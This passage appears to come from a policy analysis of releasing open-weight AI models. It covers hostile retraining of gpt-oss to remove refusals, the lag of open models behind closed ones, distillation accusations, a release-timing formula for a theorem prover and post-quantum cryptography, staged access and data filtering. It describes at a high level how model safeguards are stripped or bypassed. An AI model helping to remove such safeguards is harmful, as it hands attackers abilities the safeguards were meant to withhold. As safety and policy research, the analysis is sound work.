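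Retraining removed almost all refusals without making the model less capable. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference, and no version did better than o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints from the testers.

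OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the retrained model stayed below the company's "High" threshold in both fields, and that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. OpenAI went ahead with the release.

Wallace and colleagues retrained only their own model, gpt-oss. The other open models might also have improved with hostile retraining, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, the team had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, and a determined attacker might find better methods.

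Wallace and colleagues also point out a weakness in judging releases by marginal risk. If each new open model is only 5% more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless, yet the danger nearly doubles after 14 releases. They recommend considering absolute risk as well. They expected that even small open models might one day reach the High threshold, and a year later Z.ai released a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

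### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of a release depends partly on how far open models are behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this by taking an open model's score on a broad index and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model reached it. Others have used different tests:

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
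|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (American) | 6 |
| Epoch AI | General | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The lag grows every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. All these figures compare public models. Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find cryptographic weaknesses, so open models may take longer to match those models.

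The cyber figures are harder to interpret. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so its figure of 4 to 7 months suggests that open models are catching up. But AISI tested GLM-5.2 against models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the best closed American models. Fasano and colleagues then found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks much as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 slightly further back on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests.

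Lean is one area where an open model, Leanstral, has done well. On FLTEval, it solved 43.2% of the tasks in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed general model released five months earlier, at a seventh of the cost. This is a single test, published by Leanstral's developer. Closed or unreleased models still produced most of the year's major theorems.

Amazon Ergo shows how the lag affects marginal risk. Amazon published its weights on 1 December, almost four weeks after those of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and Ergo scored 323 to Kimi's 337. Anyone seeking an open model for a harmful purpose could already download a better one. Ergo might be stronger in a particular field, but its release probably added little risk. Publishing the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model with a score of 368, would instead give attackers an ability that they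 could otherwise use only under Anthropic's supervision.

### Arguments for and against openness

Kapoor and colleagues list innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making among the benefits of openness. Users can trust a Lean proof without trusting the company that made the prover, but if the prover is closed, they still depend on that company's prices and rules. With an open prover, a university or small software company can keep verifying its code whatever happens to the supplier.

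Open models are often cheap too. A long simulated attack in AISI's tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Low prices help attackers just as much as they help defenders who have to check a lot of code.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated and says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. Both may be right, because Hugging Face has the engineers to use an open model in an emergency and most hospitals don't.

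The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the strongest recent political attack on open models in November 2026. In their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare Chinese open models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. They expect models to be harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The chairs looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

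On safety, the chairs say that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite attacks on several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacks show that criminals use open models, but they don't establish marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools.

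The chairs also accuse major Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They say the developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that distillation was one of several factors in China's progress. To the extent that distillation explains that progress, keeping a model closed protects its abilities less than it seems to, because customers can copy some of them by training on its answers to ordinary questions. A reasoning model's long worked solutions are especially useful for this, as the imitation experiments showed.

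Most of the chairs' complaints concern China rather than openness. They say the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". An American open model would reduce dependence on China, but its developer couldn't recall it either, and criminals could retrain it just as easily.

Lawfare argues that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on improving security. That may be true in the long run, but a delay of a few months can still help if defenders use the time. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. These defenders had about five months' head start on GLM-5.3 and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

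### Releasing a prover before or after the move to new codes

Suppose a company has trained a prover stronger than any open one. It could publish the weights in December 2026, or wait until major systems have moved to post-quantum codes. The exposure-gap formula can help compare these choices. The gap is again six months, but now it runs from the first practical attack on today's codes to the day a hospital finishes replacing them. A release brings the attack forward by *a* months and the replacement forward by *s* months.

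Both numbers depend on when somebody else would publish an equally good prover. If that would happen in *L* months, releasing now gives everyone the prover *L* months early. Suppose attackers convert a share *p* of that time into faster attacks, and defenders convert a share *q* into faster protection. Then *a* = *pL* and *s* = *qL*, so

gap = 6 + (*p* − *q*) × *L*

These are the gaps for some invented values:

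| The prover's main use | *p* | *q* | Gap if *L* = 3 | Gap if *L* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking new software | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 months | 1.2 months |
| Both equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Finding attacks on codes | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7.8 months | 13.2 months |

Releasing now is better whenever *q* is larger than *p*. *L* affects only how much the decision matters. If a company's prover is no better than existing open ones, *L* is zero and the decision does not affect the gap.

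In Raschka's examples, major open models were 64 to 175 days behind closed ones at release, so *L* might be two to six months for a company that opened its best public model. This limits what one company can achieve by waiting on its own. A six-month delay would last until June 2027, years before US agencies have to replace their codes. Unless every developer of a comparable model also waits, somebody will almost certainly publish one long before those deadlines. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note that American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

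The share *p* should be small for a prover that only answers formal questions, since it could have done only part of Mythos's work on HAWK. It would be much larger for a general model that can do all of that work. Leanstral can edit files and run commands, so an open prover may be closer to a general model than its name suggests.

The share *q* depends on who the defenders are and what they already have. The companies that write encryption software could use an open prover to check their new post-quantum code. Yao mentions an existing Lean framework for proofs about cryptographic protocols and a tool that translates Rust programs into Lean. But if those companies already have access to a closed prover, publishing the weights would add little. And if the hospital is waiting for money or for a supplier that has gone out of business, no prover will get it the new codes sooner.

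The answer also changes if the post-quantum codes have flaws. An open prover would let many more academics test these codes before most organisations rely on them, as Anthropic did with HAWK. If the company waited to release the prover until everyone had switched, the first flaws might appear just after the hospital had spent years installing the new codes, and the hospital would have to start again. The formula leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that the new codes work.

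On these assumptions, a company should publish a narrow prover now and hold back a general model that is good at attacking codes. The decision is difficult when the company doesn't know a model's *p* and *q*.

### Staged access

Testing the model before release can help with that uncertainty. Suppose *L* is three months, and the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its prover is mainly useful for checking software and a 20% chance that it is mainly useful for attacks, with the values in the table. Releasing it immediately would change the gap by

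0.8 × (−1.2) + 0.2 × 1.8 = −0.6 months

on average. If the company instead spent half a month on tests that always gave the right answer, and published only a harmless prover, the average change would be

0.8 × (−0.4 × 2.5) = −0.8 months

The tests are worth the delay even though defenders get half a month less to benefit from the release. If the chance of a dangerous prover were below 10%, releasing immediately would be better. But a cautious company might still run the tests, because it can end a delay at any time but can't undo a release.

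Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The delay helps only if bad results can stop the release or if the partners can fix what they find. Two weeks is a short time to repair software that hospitals and water companies use, and the safeguards Z.ai shipped were easy to bypass.

Project Glasswing gave defenders months instead of weeks, and Anthropic kept the weights. In the formula, this staged access raises *s* for the chosen defenders and for everyone who installs their fixes, while *a* stays close to zero unless somebody steals or distils the model. The drawback is that one company decides who counts as a defender. A small hospital is unlikely to be chosen, though it still benefits if its suppliers are chosen.

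With formal reasoning, a company can also publish proofs without publishing the prover. It could verify widely used post-quantum software, much as Anthropic did with 123 open-source libraries, and release the verified code with its proofs. Attackers would get the proofs too, but they would learn mainly that certain attacks can't work. The proofs might still help others train a rival prover, so this option slows the spread of proving ability without stopping it.

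### Filtered training data

Developers who want to publish a model's weights can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially about biological weapons, out of the training text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount of biology data. After similar training to remove refusals, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as expected from its general ability, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

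Halving a dataset is a weak test of filtering, because a model can learn most facts from the half that remains. Wallace and colleagues cite a more optimistic 2025 paper by O'Brien and others, which reports that filtering can build tamper-resistant safeguards into open models. Filtering also has an advantage over refusal training, since an attacker who removes a model's refusals gets only what the model has learned.

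Filtering training data should work less well for mathematics than for biology. An attack on a cryptographic scheme may need only well-known mathematics, as the one on HAWK did. Removing that mathematics from the training data would make a prover worse and give experts less help in testing new schemes. Leaving out deliberate practice at breaking into systems, which Z.ai chose to include, would harm a prover's users much less.
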